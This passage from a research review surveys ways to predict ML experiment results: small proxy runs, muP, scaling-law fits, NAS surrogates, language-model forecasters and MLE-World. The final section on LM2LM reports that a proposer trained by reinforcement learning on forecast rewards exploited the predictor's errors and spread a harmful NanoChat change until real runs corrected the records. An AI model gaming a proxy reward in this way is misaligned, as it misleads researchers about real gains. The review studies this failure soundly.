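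Some of the larger claims were wrong even for small models. Wen and colleagues nearly doubled AdamW's speed in one popular 100-million-parameter test just by correcting its learning rate, so earlier researchers had been comparing their optimizers with a badly tuned baseline. Such a baseline can make a proxy misleading even if scale makes no difference.

By 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's gain over AdamW no longer carried over to benchmarks. With eight times the Chinchilla amount of text, AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon 66.98%. Curves fitted to 16 runs predict that Muon's loss will also be slightly higher than AdamW's at 7 billion parameters. That would reverse their ranking by loss, but the prediction is for a model nearly six times larger than any in the study. Kimi K2, a much larger model, was nevertheless trained with a variant of Muon.

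The ranking also depended on the amount of text. Muon was the best optimizer up to four times the Chinchilla amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Loss curves could cross several times within a single run as the learning rate fell towards the end, so Wen and colleagues recommend comparing optimizers only after training has finished. In DataDecide, partly trained models worked just as well as finished ones for comparing corpora, so stopping early seems safer there than when comparing optimizers.

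In a separate 2025 benchmark, Semenov and colleagues reached a different ranking, with two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. The most thoroughly tuned experiments by Semenov's team used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, whereas Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000, which is better suited to training on many chips. A small experiment on a few chips can therefore favour the wrong optimizer even when the model is the right size.

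### Gains that appear only at scale

The opposite error is to reject an idea because it barely helps small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in past advances in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate was that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and could account for a gain of less than 10 times. Adding published estimates for other innovations still left the total below 100 times.

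They measure an innovation by how many times less computation the new method needs to match the old one. Suppose the reducible part of the loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ for the old method and $bC^{-\beta}$ for the new one. The old method's result with computation $C$ then takes the new method only $C/f(C)$, where

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1 - \alpha/\beta}$$

If the two exponents are equal, the gain $f(C)$ is the same at every scale, so a small experiment measures it correctly. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the gain grows with compute.

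The clearest example is the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In small experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the computation used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that an early version of the Transformer was 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, they attribute 88% of the efficiency gain they can account for to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training text.

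A group that could run only small proxies would have seen a useful gain from the Transformer but badly underestimated how much it helps large models. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better. A group relying on small models would reject such a method without learning that it works at larger scale.

Their other results are more encouraging for proxies. When they removed several improvements made to the Transformer since 2017, its loss still fell with increasing computation at almost the same rate. The gain from switching between Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, and a simpler optimizer was also roughly constant. Small experiments may therefore reliably predict the effects of many routine changes, but they may be least reliable for the rare design changes that matter most.

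The evidence for the large gains depends on a long extrapolation from models of at most 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the LSTM's measured exponent and that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The earlier estimate of 22,000, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), was based instead on published results for hundreds of past models. That study also tested whether exponents had changed over time and reported that the effect was negligible.

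*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large models and illustrates this with an extreme formula, $\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the training computation. Doubling $A$ from 10 to 20 doubles the capability of a model with $T = 100$ but does not change that of a model with $T = 5$, so an experiment at $T = 5$ would miss the improvement.

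The paper also suggests another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they looked for them, since they expected to train larger and larger models. If so, the history is weaker evidence of how often useful ideas depend on scale in general. For laboratories that still plan to train larger models, though, small proxies are most likely to miss methods of this kind.

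### Adjusting the settings for size

Hyperparameter transfer removes one source of bias, poorly chosen settings for the larger model. Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Maximal update parametrization (muP) adjusts them so that values tuned on a narrow network also work on a wide one.

Each unit in a network sums signals from the layer below, and a wider layer supplies more of them. Optimizers like Adam change every weight by about the learning rate, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. Widening the layers from 256 to 1,024 units therefore makes each step change the output about four times as much. For such optimizers, muP compensates by dividing the learning rate of the inner layers by four, and it also adjusts the initial weights and the output layer. If a learning rate of 0.008 works best at width 256,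 the developer uses 0.002 at width 1,024.

In its basic form, muP accounts only for changes in width, so developers need another way to adjust the settings for a deeper network, a longer run or a different batch size. It also transfers settings only within one recipe, so developers cannot use it to predict whether that recipe will still beat another at full scale.

Wen and colleagues describe the theory behind muP, a series of papers called Tensor Programs, as pivotal, but say that fitting curves to the best settings is now common practice for large models. They did this themselves. For each important setting $h$, they fitted

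$$h(N, D) = kN^{-p}D^{-q} + m$$

to the best values they had found in 12 combinations of model size $N$ and amount of text $D$. They then checked the prediction by carrying out a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they found.

This is a good result, though the check covered one optimizer and a model little more than twice the size of the largest one used in the fit. The method assumes the best settings follow the same smooth curve beyond the range of the fit. An error of 0.003 could also hide or exaggerate a gain of similar size.

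### Extrapolating from several sizes

Ranking options at a single small size assumes that their curves never cross. A scaling-law fit drops this assumption by training each option at several sizes and extending its curve to full scale. A common form is

$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $E$ is the loss that remains however much computation the developer uses. The fit assumes that the curve keeps its shape all the way to the target.

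Removing the bias adds noise. With the two crossing recipes, B is 0.010 worse at $C = 1$ and 0.0006 worse at $C = 100$. A straight line through these two gaps, plotted against the logarithm of computation, correctly predicts that B will be ahead at $C = 10{,}000$. But the predicted gap is twice the second gap minus the first, so its standard error is $\sqrt{5}$ times that of a gap measured at one size.

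With the same seed noise of 0.010 at every size, the predicted lead reaches two standard errors only after 52 runs of each recipe at each of the two sizes. Together these runs take slightly more computation than one full-scale run, whereas measuring the gap directly would take 29 full-scale runs of each recipe. Even so, most groups use far less computation for a single comparison, and with only a few runs the extrapolation could easily predict the wrong winner.

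This trade-off may explain why none of the eight kinds of scaling-law fit that Magnusson and colleagues tried in DataDecide made better decisions for the same computation than ranking the corpora at one size. They suggest that better fits could still improve on this, because a ranking at one size cannot predict that two corpora will swap places at a larger size.

To predict benchmark scores, researchers usually predict the loss first and then use a second curve to convert it to accuracy. This assumes that the relation between loss and accuracy will also hold for larger models. According to Patel and colleagues, a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues found that only a minority of scaling laws for downstream tasks extrapolate reliably.

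Patel and colleagues found that a method can fit early results well and still predict later ones poorly. They used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to predict its accuracy at 1.4 million steps. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, every method fitted the early results with an R² above 0.9, but the fit based on loss missed the final accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The team's own measures, based on written solutions, missed by 0.3 points. Across ten benchmarks, these measures had less than half the average error, but they gave the best prediction on only five.

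An inaccurate scaling law can also misdirect a whole field. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for splitting computation between model size and training text, and in 2022 the Chinchilla study showed that developers should use much more text. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that attributes the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models and to not counting some of their parameters. The two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan tested, but the older one is less efficient for larger models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the scale of training in 2023, the older rule would have required 3.7 times as much computation as the newer one.

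### Predicting large boards from small ones

Scaling laws have also worked for the board game Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. With little training computation, the best programs on each board played barely better than random. With more, their strength rose steadily until it levelled off near perfect play.

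The curves had the same shape on every board and shifted in a regular way as the board grew, so Jones could fit them on small boards and predict how strong a program would become on a larger board with a given amount of computation. The predictions improved as he included more of the smaller boards.

Predicting large runs from small ones is easier in Hex than in language modelling. The rules are the same on every board, every game has an exact result, and small boards need so little computation that one researcher could train many programs. Jones also predicted only how a single method would improve. He did not test whether the better of two methods on a small board stays better on a large one, which researchers choosing between corpora or optimizers need to know.

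## How well models predict results before a run

An outcome predictor forecasts an experiment's result without even a small proxy run, which would still take some training. Researchers first used such predictors on a large scale in architecture search, where a program looks for good neural-network designs.

### A table of every experiment

Comparing two search methods used to mean training thousands of networks for each. In 2019, Ying and colleagues removed that need for one family of small image-recognition networks by training every design in advance. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) describes their benchmark, NAS-Bench-101, which covers 423,624 designs. Ying's team trained each design three times at each of four training lengths, from 4 to 108 passes through the training images, producing over 5 million trained models. A search method can now look up a design's accuracy in the benchmark,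 so a comparison takes seconds on an ordinary computer.

A search method can use the table much like a game simulator. The table returns a result for any design in the family with almost no computation, although the stored results contain seed noise.

The computation was done earlier, when Ying and colleagues trained the designs to fill the table. *Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* (2020) gives a training time of about 0.7 GPU-hours per design. If that figure refers to a single run with the largest budget, the twelve runs of each design took about 3.1 GPU-hours and the whole table took about 1.3 million.

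Nobody can fill such a table for the families that researchers normally search, which contain more than $10^{18}$ designs. To build the benchmark NAS-Bench-301, Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020, *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*) trained about 60,000 networks from one of these families and fitted surrogates, models that predict the accuracy of the rest. The best surrogate explained 89% of the variation in accuracy among networks left out of the fitting. A search that would have used thousands of GPU-hours takes a few seconds with a surrogate.

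The test networks came from the same family as the training networks, and each search method supplied the same share of both sets. The surrogate was therefore predicting results that lay between known ones, which is easier than predicting how a new kind of design will perform. Zela and colleagues note that the field would need more expressive families of networks to discover something as new as the Transformer.

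### When a prediction beats a measurement

Zela and colleagues also claim that a surrogate can be more accurate than a real training run. They tested this on NAS-Bench-101, which has three results for each design. They fitted a surrogate to the first result of every design and compared its predictions with the average of the other two. The surrogate's error was 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.45 points when the first result was used as the prediction.

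A surrogate can predict a design's result more accurately than a single run can, because similar designs usually perform similarly and fitting many of them at once averages out some of the luck in each run. It needed about 21,500 designs, 5% of the table, to reach that accuracy.

If each result equals the design's true accuracy plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$, the gap between one run and the average of two others has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{1 + 1/2}$ and an average size of about $0.98s$. An average gap of 0.45 points therefore implies that $s$ is about 0.46 points. Even someone who knew every design's true accuracy would miss the two-run average by 0.26 points on average, because that average is noisy too. The surrogate misses it by 0.34 points, so it predicts about as well as an average of 2.7 separate runs of each design would.

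The claim therefore holds only against a measurement with very few repeats. Zela and colleagues point out that a table with enough runs per design would match the surrogate. They left out any network that scored below 50% in any of its three runs, so the comparison does not show whether the surrogate can predict a failed run.

### Asking a language model

A surrogate of this kind needs every experiment described in the same format, such as a graph of network operations. Most ideas in ML research don't fit a single format, but a language model can read a description of almost any change, along with the code that implements it.

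In early tests, researchers asked language models to choose the better of two options before either was run. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) reviews these studies. The models picked the better ML program more often than chance but far from perfectly, and models fine-tuned on past outcomes did best at comparing research ideas. The ForeAgent system uses such comparisons and a confidence threshold to select which program to run. A choice between two options does not show how large the difference is, so Bansal and colleagues asked models to predict a score instead.

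The team used eight small tasks from past Kaggle competitions, in which people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. Each task started with a working program that would have placed near the middle of its competition's leaderboard. For every task, three language models each proposed four changes to the program, then two further changes to each of the four resulting programs. This produced 288 ideas, of which 269 had usable results and predictions. In half of the cases, the team asked for plausible changes that would lower the score, so that outcomes would vary.

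Five models then predicted the new score from the task description, the current program and its score, the idea, and the code that implemented the idea. To combine tasks with different metrics, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation of score changes on the same task.

| Model | $R^2$ | Correct direction | Slope of predicted on actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
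| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

The best model's predictions and the actual score changes shared about half of their variance. Many ideas barely changed the score, and the direction of those changes may have depended on the particular data split. All five models predicted the direction correctly more often when the team left these ideas out.

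The models often mispredicted how well their own ideas would work. When asked for improvements, Kimi K3 raised the score only 52% of the time, compared with 88% for Fable 5.1.

More reasoning improved the predictions of the three strongest models, and raised Opus 5.5's $R^2$ from 0.35 at the lowest setting to 0.49 at the highest. The models did not favour their own ideas. It also mattered little which model wrote the code, since 58 of 66 ideas gave nearly the same result when a second model implemented them. This helps prediction, because an idea whose effect depended on who coded it would have no single result to predict.

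The predictors had no records of earlier experiments on these tasks, but the competitions are public and some are many years old, so the models' pretraining data probably included discussions of similar solutions. Each real run also had to finish within 15 minutes. The study therefore tests predictions about small, familiar problems. Bansal and colleagues list the lack of language-model training runs as one of the study's limitations.

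### What half the variance is worth

A research group mainly wants to know how good an idea it will get by running the one with the highest forecast. Bansal and colleagues answer this with a simple Gaussian model. Let $x$ be an idea's actual change in score and $f$ its forecast, each measured in standard deviations from its own average. Let $r$ be the correlation between them, so that $R^2 = r^2$. If $x$ and $f$ follow a joint bell curve, then

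$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid f] = r f$$

Among $N$ ideas, the highest forecast lies on average some number $m_N$ of standard deviations above the mean, and so does the highest actual change. Running the idea with the highest forecast therefore gains $r\,m_N$ on average, while running the best idea would gain $m_N$. The ratio is

$$\frac{r\,m_N}{m_N} = r = \sqrt{R^2}$$

For Opus 5.5 this is $\sqrt{0.49} = 0.70$. With sixteen ideas, $m_N$ is 1.77, so the idea it ranks first would be 1.24 standard deviations better than the average idea, while the best idea would be 1.77 better. A predictor that leaves about half the variance unexplained can therefore get 70% of the available gain with a single run. The forecasts also don't have to be the right size, because doubling all of them leaves the ranking unchanged.

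The 70% is measured relative to the average idea, and half of the ideas in this study were meant to do harm. Including them makes the outcomes more varied and the good ideas easier to pick out. If a group considered only ideas it expected to work, and this halved the variance of the outcomes but left the predictor's errors the same size, the predictor's $R^2$ would fall from 0.49 to 0.32. The expected share of the best gain would fall from 70% to 57%.

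Combining the tasks also hides large differences between them. Opus 5.5 had an $R^2$ of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, so its favourite idea would gain 97% as much as the best idea on the first task and 62% as much on the second. GPT-6 Astra's $R^2$ was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, where its favourite would gain only 14% as much as the best idea. A group starting on a new problem would not know in advance how well the model would predict its results.

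However, the study may underestimate how well the models predict. The team ran each idea only once, so some of the variation that the forecasts missed was unpredictable noise.

### What past experiments add

Wang and colleagues used their 2,653 experiments to measure how much a predictor improves when it can read earlier results. They put records of past experiments in Claude Opus 5's prompt, without training the model further. They compared its predictions with those of the same model without records, and with those of a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the median gain of the most similar past changes.

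In the first test, the records came from the same setting as the new experiments, with the same base model, data and measure of success.

| Setting | Records in prompt | New experiments | Rank correlation without records | With records | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, OLMo3-100M | 320 | 160 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Pretraining, diffusion language model | 536 | 125 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
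| Further training on mathematics | 180 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 34 | 115 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Making a finished model run faster | 457 | 98 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

On average, giving the predictor records raised the rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. If the results follow a bell curve, it ranked about 79% of pairs of experiments correctly with records, compared with 68% without them. The final correlation was lowest for reinforcement learning on code, where it had only 34 records. Those experiments were also by far the most expensive, so a group may have the fewest records in the settings where good predictions would save the most.

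Records helped more than a better model or longer reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models on the OLMo3-100M experiments. The rank correlations between predicted and actual results ranged from -0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without. Without records, raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

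In a harder test, the researchers predicted the effects of 71 changes on each of five kinds of small language model, using 244 records from the other four kinds. They removed the tested changes and their near-duplicates from those records. They describe this precaution only for this test, so close variants of recorded changes may have helped the predictions in the first test.

Across settings, records raised the average rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, which means the share of pairs ordered correctly rose from about 72% to 77%. The correlation rose for all five models, but for two of them the 95% interval for the improvement includes zero. The predicted gains were off by an average of 0.0122 bits per byte with records and 0.0131 without them. Both errors are more than twice the typical seed noise in these experiments, so the predictor was better at ordering changes than at estimating their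 size.

The five models are similar in size, are all trained to predict the next token, and are scored on the same ten benchmarks. Even the modest differences between them were enough to make the nearest-neighbour method predict poorly, with an average rank correlation of only 0.36. On Nanochat, one of the five, the correlation was -0.17, which is worse than chance.

A record is useful only if the predictor understands what the recorded change replaced. The nearest-neighbour method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would improve Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte, because similar changes had often helped recipes in the other settings. But Nanochat's standard recipe already uses Muon, and the variant did 0.036 worse than that recipe. Opus 5, without any records, predicted that it would do 0.035 worse, presumably because it could read in the description that the recipe already used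 Muon.

### Choosing which experiments to run

A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee that a predictor will find the best few experiments. Wang and colleagues therefore shuffled the test experiments into groups of 16 and let each method choose three from every group. They measured regret, the gain of the best experiment in the group minus the gain of the best one chosen:

$$\text{regret} = \max_{\text{all } 16} g \; - \; \max_{\text{chosen } 3} g$$

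Records from the same setting reduced regret by an average of 58%, and records from other settings reduced average regret by 52%. The differences in the second case are small in bits per byte.

| Target | Random choice | Without records | Records from other settings | Seed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M | 0.0131 | 0.0043 | 0.0022 | 0.0054 |
| OLMo3-190M | 0.0084 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 | 0.0052 |
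| Qwen3 | 0.0151 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 | 0.0051 |
| Marin | 0.0107 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0034 |
| Nanochat | 0.0083 | 0.0049 | 0.0022 | 0.0057 |

Most of the improvement over random choice came from the language model's prior knowledge. On average, the model reduced regret by 0.0086 without records, and adding records reduced it by a further 0.0013. The paper's abstract reports that records cut regret by 78% for Qwen3, but this amounts to 0.0007 bits per byte. Repeating a training run with another seed would typically change its score by several times as much.

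The team averaged regret over 200 shuffles, but every shuffle used the same 71 results, each from a single run, so more shuffles would not remove the noise in those results. There is good evidence that a language model can discard weak candidates before anyone runs them, but much weaker evidence that it can tell two strong ones apart.

Wang and colleagues also tested the predictor over eight rounds of research on OLMo3-100M. In each round, 16 new ideas were added, and the predictor chose three to run from all those still available, after being given the results of its earlier choices. The best gain found was 15.8% larger when the predictor started with 244 records from the same setting than when it started with none, and 11.6% larger when it started with 244 records from other settings. These figures are averages over five trials, which all drew their ideas from the same pool of 231.

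The budget of 24 runs excludes the compute used to produce the initial records. At about 18 GPU-hours per experiment, the 24 runs take about 430 GPU-hours, whereas the 244 records from the same setting took about 4,400. Gathering the records for this project alone would not make sense, but they are useful if a group already has them from earlier work or can reuse them in many later projects.

The predictions themselves cost little. Scoring 16 ideas with Opus 5 costs about $6.30, roughly 5% of the cost of a typical experiment.

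### Learning from half a million programs

A predictor that is given records in its prompt can use only what fits there. Ko and colleagues instead trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on the logs of 497,056 ML programs. Their system, MLE-World, takes a program, a summary of its data, the installed software and the time limit, and predicts what the program would print, including any error message and the validation score.

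They tested it on 1,700 programs not in the training data. Its predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of them, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models they prompted without training. A prediction counted as a match if it would lead a programmer to the same repair or, when the program worked, if the main score was within 15% of the real one. That is a loose standard for research, since the optimizers Akhtar and colleagues compared differed in loss by only 3% to 5%.

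MLE-World predicted scores to within 5% of the real value for 78.1% of the programs that produced one. A rule that ignored the code and guessed the usual score for the task and stage of work did so for 55.2%, so much of the apparent skill at predicting scores comes from knowing the task. Reading the code helped much more with predicting errors. MLE-World correctly predicted whether a program would fail, and with what type of error, for 86.4% of programs, compared with only 34.2% for the same rule.

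The training and test programs come from the same 17 Kaggle tasks. The team removed near-duplicates, so the test programs are new, but MLE-World was trained on tens of thousands of other attempts at most of the tasks. On 300 programs from three tasks outside its training data, it matched the real output 53.3% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the best prompted model, though that model was slightly better at naming the error type. Since most of these programs failed, the test shows little about how well MLE-World predicts scores on new tasks.

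Half a million real executions were feasible because the programs are small. Ko and colleagues report that programs MLE-World predicted would succeed ran for a median of 115 seconds, and those it predicted would crash ran for a median of 3 seconds. In another of their tests, randomly chosen programs ran for 260 seconds on average. At that rate, all 497,056 executions would take about 36,000 hours on one machine. The same number of experiments at 65 GPU-hours each, which is typical of the corpus that Wang and colleagues collected, would take 32 million GPU-hours and cost about $97 million.

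### Searching with predicted outputs

Ko and colleagues then used MLE-World to guide AIDE, which normally runs every program it writes. At each step, the guided system wrote four candidate programs, predicted their outputs and produced one program to run. They tried five ways to use the predictions. Best-of-N picks the highest predicted score, and UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty. Pairwise, an extension of ForeAgent's approach, has a language model compare candidates two at a time. Sequential revises a program several times using predicted feedback, and Fusion combines ideas from all four candidates.

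The researchers also added a confidence gate, which skips the real run when the confidence of MLE-World's prediction is high enough and continues the search from the predicted output. The gate always runs a program whose predicted score is the best so far, because the final submission needs a real result. The scores below are the percentage of human leaderboard entries that the final submission beat, averaged over 17 tasks and three seeds, with 12 hours per trial.

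| Method | Score without gate | Score with gate | Hours of real execution without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE alone | 45.4 | – | 9.9 | – |
| Sequential | 51.3 | 55.4 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| UCB | 52.1 | 51.1 | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Best-of-N | 50.2 | 52.9 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| Fusion | 47.5 | 52.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Pairwise | 47.1 | 48.3 | 7.8 | 5.1 |

All five guided methods scored higher than AIDE alone and spent less time on real runs. Some of the differences are small compared with their uncertainty, such as Pairwise's lead of 1.7 points with a standard error of 2.5. The gate cut real execution time by 30% to 40%, with no clear loss in quality.

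The comparison favours the guided search because only MLE-World had learned from half a million earlier attempts at these tasks. Ko and colleagues did not test AIDE with access to the logs of those attempts, so it is unclear how much of the benefit requires a trained predictor.

A more controlled test found that MLE-World helped mainly by predicting which programs would run properly. The researchers stopped at 153 points in the search, generated four programs at each and ran all of them. Picking one of the four at random gave an average score of 10.9. Picking at random from those MLE-World predicted would run properly raised the average to 16.4, mainly because more of the chosen programs produced a valid submission. Picking the program with the highest predicted score from that group added another 0.7, less than the standard error of 0.8.

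Nearly all of the gain in this test came from avoiding broken programs. This saves time for an agent whose programs usually crash, but it would help less in a research group that already has working code and needs to choose the best of several recipes. Even choosing by the real validation scores of all four programs reached only 19.8, so better score predictions had limited room to improve the result.

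### Large surprises

The most valuable experiments often have results that nobody expected. Bansal and colleagues report that all five of their models underestimated large changes. For ideas that improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted an average improvement of about 1.2.

However, any imperfect forecaster tends to show this pattern. Ideas with extreme results include those that did better or worse than anyone could have known, so forecasts for them will look too cautious afterwards. A group has to read the relation in the other direction, because it sees the forecast first. The slope of predicted on actual changes and the slope of actual on predicted changes multiply to give $R^2$:

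$$b_{\text{predicted on actual}} \times b_{\text{actual on predicted}} = R^2$$

For Opus 5.5, the second slope is $0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80$, so a predicted change of one standard deviation was followed by an actual change of about 0.8 standard deviations on average. For the other four models, the actual change was between 0.6 and 0.7. By this measure the forecasts were too extreme, and a group should shrink them before using them, even though the largest successes will still exceed their forecasts.

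Two examples from the study show which large effects a model can predict. One task was to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed, and one proposed change added a column showing whether the giver's username was known. A known giver strongly suggests that the request succeeded. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual improvement was 2.75. In the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed much stronger regularization, a penalty on large weights, for an early part of the program. The change was meant to lower the score, and Opus 5.5 predicted a loss of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score improved by 1.00. The pizza result follows from the meaning of the data, while the dog-breed result depends on how parts of the program interact during training, which is harder to work out from the code.

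Wang and colleagues asked for the median gain of each experiment, which can also hide possible surprises. In Plaat's example, the slot machine that pays 1,000 dollars with probability 0.002 has a median payoff of zero, the same as a machine that never pays. An idea with a small chance of a very large gain would likewise get a forecast near zero, and a group that ran only the experiments with the highest forecasts would never test it.

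The uncertainty bonus in UCB is meant to give such ideas a chance. In the Improve stage, where AIDE changes programs that already work, Ko and colleagues found that searches scored 45.4 on average with the bonus and 38.6 without it. That difference is about 1.6 standard errors, based on the variation between seeds, so it may be partly luck. The bonus also measures only the uncertainty in MLE-World's prediction of whether a program will run without an error. It doesn't measure how far the program's score might exceed the prediction, so it could favour a program that is likely to crash over one with a small chance of a breakthrough.

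## What happens when predictions and real runs drive the research loop

Most of the prediction tests so far used a fixed list of ideas. In a research loop, the forecasts help decide which ideas come next, so a small weakness in the predictor can lead to more and more errors. Suppose a predictor orders every pair of ideas correctly, except that it ranks ideas containing one harmful change above all others. If 2% of ideas contain that change, about 4% of pairs compare an idea that has it with one that doesn't, so the predictor orders 96% of pairs correctly. A system that learns from these forecasts will propose the harmful change more often. Once half of its ideas contain the change, the predictor gets half of all pairs wrong, which is no better than guessing, even though the predictor has not changed.

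### Training a proposer on forecasts

LM2LM, the system that Lin and colleagues built, tries to prevent this with a small number of real runs. It uses three language models. The proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, is an open model with 27 billion parameters that suggests changes to a training recipe. The predictor, GPT-6 Sol, forecasts the gain from each change. The builder, GPT-6 Astra, writes the code for the changes that get a real run. Training alters only the proposer's weights. It works as follows:

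1. The team runs 100 experiments and puts the results in the predictor's prompt.
2. The proposer receives 256 research situations, each a task with a short history of experiments, and writes eight proposals for each.
3. The predictor forecasts a gain $\hat{g}$ for every proposal. The main part of the reward is $\hat{g}/\tau$, cut off at -6 and +6, where $\tau$ reflects the task's seed noise and the spread of the forecasts. A small bonus favours less common kinds of change.
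4. Reinforcement learning makes proposals more likely if their reward was above the average of their group of eight, and less likely if it was below.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat. After 16, 40 and 64 of the 96 training steps, the builder runs 31, 38 and 31 of the current proposals that the predictor rates highest, and the measured gains join the records in the prompt.

Over the 96 steps the predictor scores about 24,600 proposals, and only 100 of them get a real run.

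Lin and colleagues split the average real reward $J$ into two parts:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] + \mathbb{E}[\bar{g} - r]$$

Here $r$ is the forecast reward and $\bar{g}$ is the reward a real run would have given. Reinforcement learning optimizes only $r$, so it can raise the first term while the second becomes increasingly negative. The real runs in step 5 go to the highest-rated proposals because training is about to reinforce them, so overestimating their reward does the most harm.

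### When the records stay fixed

To test what the real runs contribute, the researchers trained a second proposer whose predictor kept the original 100 records throughout. They then ran each proposer's ideas on tasks outside the training set and checked how often its predictor had correctly ranked pairs of those ideas. Accuracy with fixed records fell from 0.72 at step 16 to 0.37 at step 128, well below chance. Accuracy with updated records stayed between 0.61 and 0.69 and finished at 0.61.

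The two proposers had learned to make different proposals, so the researchers also scored the same proposals with each set of records. On LM2LM's proposals at step 128, the predictor ordered 44% of pairs correctly with the original records and 61% with the updated ones.

Much of the trouble on one model family, NanoChat, came from a single change to the number of tokens the model processes before each update. The original records contained no example of this change. The predictor expected a reward of +0.7 to +1.25, but the real reward was about -1.46. With fixed records, the share of NanoChat proposals containing the change grew from about 30% to 79% by step 64. LM2LM ran seven such proposals after step 16, and five did worse than the reference recipe. The predictor then expected a reward of -1.66 for the change, and its share of proposals fell to 8%.

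Choosing which proposals to run mattered as much as running them. When the researchers picked proposals at random for the real runs, none of the first batch contained the harmful NanoChat change. The predictor kept rewarding it until the second batch, after step 40. The proposer was slow to adjust, so the change's share still rose to 80% at step 48 before it fell. The first random batch also included a change to the attention layers of OLMo-3 that happened to improve one training task by 1.43%. After that one result, the predictor began to reward the change, and it spread to 53% of the proposals on new OLMo-3 tasks, where it made the models worse on average.

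On new next-token models (the ordinary kind, which write text one token at a time), the final proposals gained an average of 0.0171 bits per byte with targeted runs and 0.0108 with random ones. A version that had 100 extra records from the prepared library of ideas but no updates during training gained 0.0148. Updating therefore helped, but by less than one might expect from the fall in pairwise accuracy.

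Another 2026 system, WMRL, also uses a language model's forecasts as rewards. Lin and colleagues write that it runs some real experiments at every training step and uses them to fit a curve that rescales the forecasts. The curve never decreases, so a proposal with a higher forecast never ends up below one with a lower forecast. Rescaling can correct forecasts that are too large overall, but if the predictor ranks a harmful change above a useful one, the curve can at best make them equal. New records can reverse the order, and MuZero needed fresh games for a similar reason.

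### How good the proposals became

The gains below come from real training runs on tasks that none of the systems had trained on. Each system made four proposals in each of 60 situations with next-token models and 18 with diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right.

| Proposer | Real records | Average gain, next-token models (0.001 bits per byte) | Average gain, diffusion models (0.01 nats per token) |
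|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | -7.94 | -4.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, records in prompt | 300 | 4.04 | 4.03 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned on successes | 300 | -22.95 | -3.72 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 6.51 | 1.98 |
| GPT-6 Sol, records in prompt | 300 | 6.15 | 4.94 |
| LM2LM | 200 | 17.06 | 7.10 |

Fine-tuning the small model on the 114 successful proposals among the 300 made it worse on next-token models. A few hundred outcomes were too few to learn from by imitation, but they were enough to help GPT-6 Sol judge thousands of new proposals. The model trained on these judgements then proposed better changes than GPT-6 Sol did, so GPT-6 Sol is apparently better at recognising good changes than at proposing them.

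LM2LM has the highest average gain on next-token models, but its lead is uneven. It beat GPT-6 Sol given 300 records in only 51.7% of the situations. Most of its advantage comes from the 12 situations with Qwen3 models, where it gained 67.58 against 29.76. Without them, its average gain was 4.42 and the best competitor's was 3.09. On NanoChat, it did worse than GPT-6 Sol given records in all 17 situations. LM2LM led more consistently on diffusion models, where it was ahead in 72.2% of situations.

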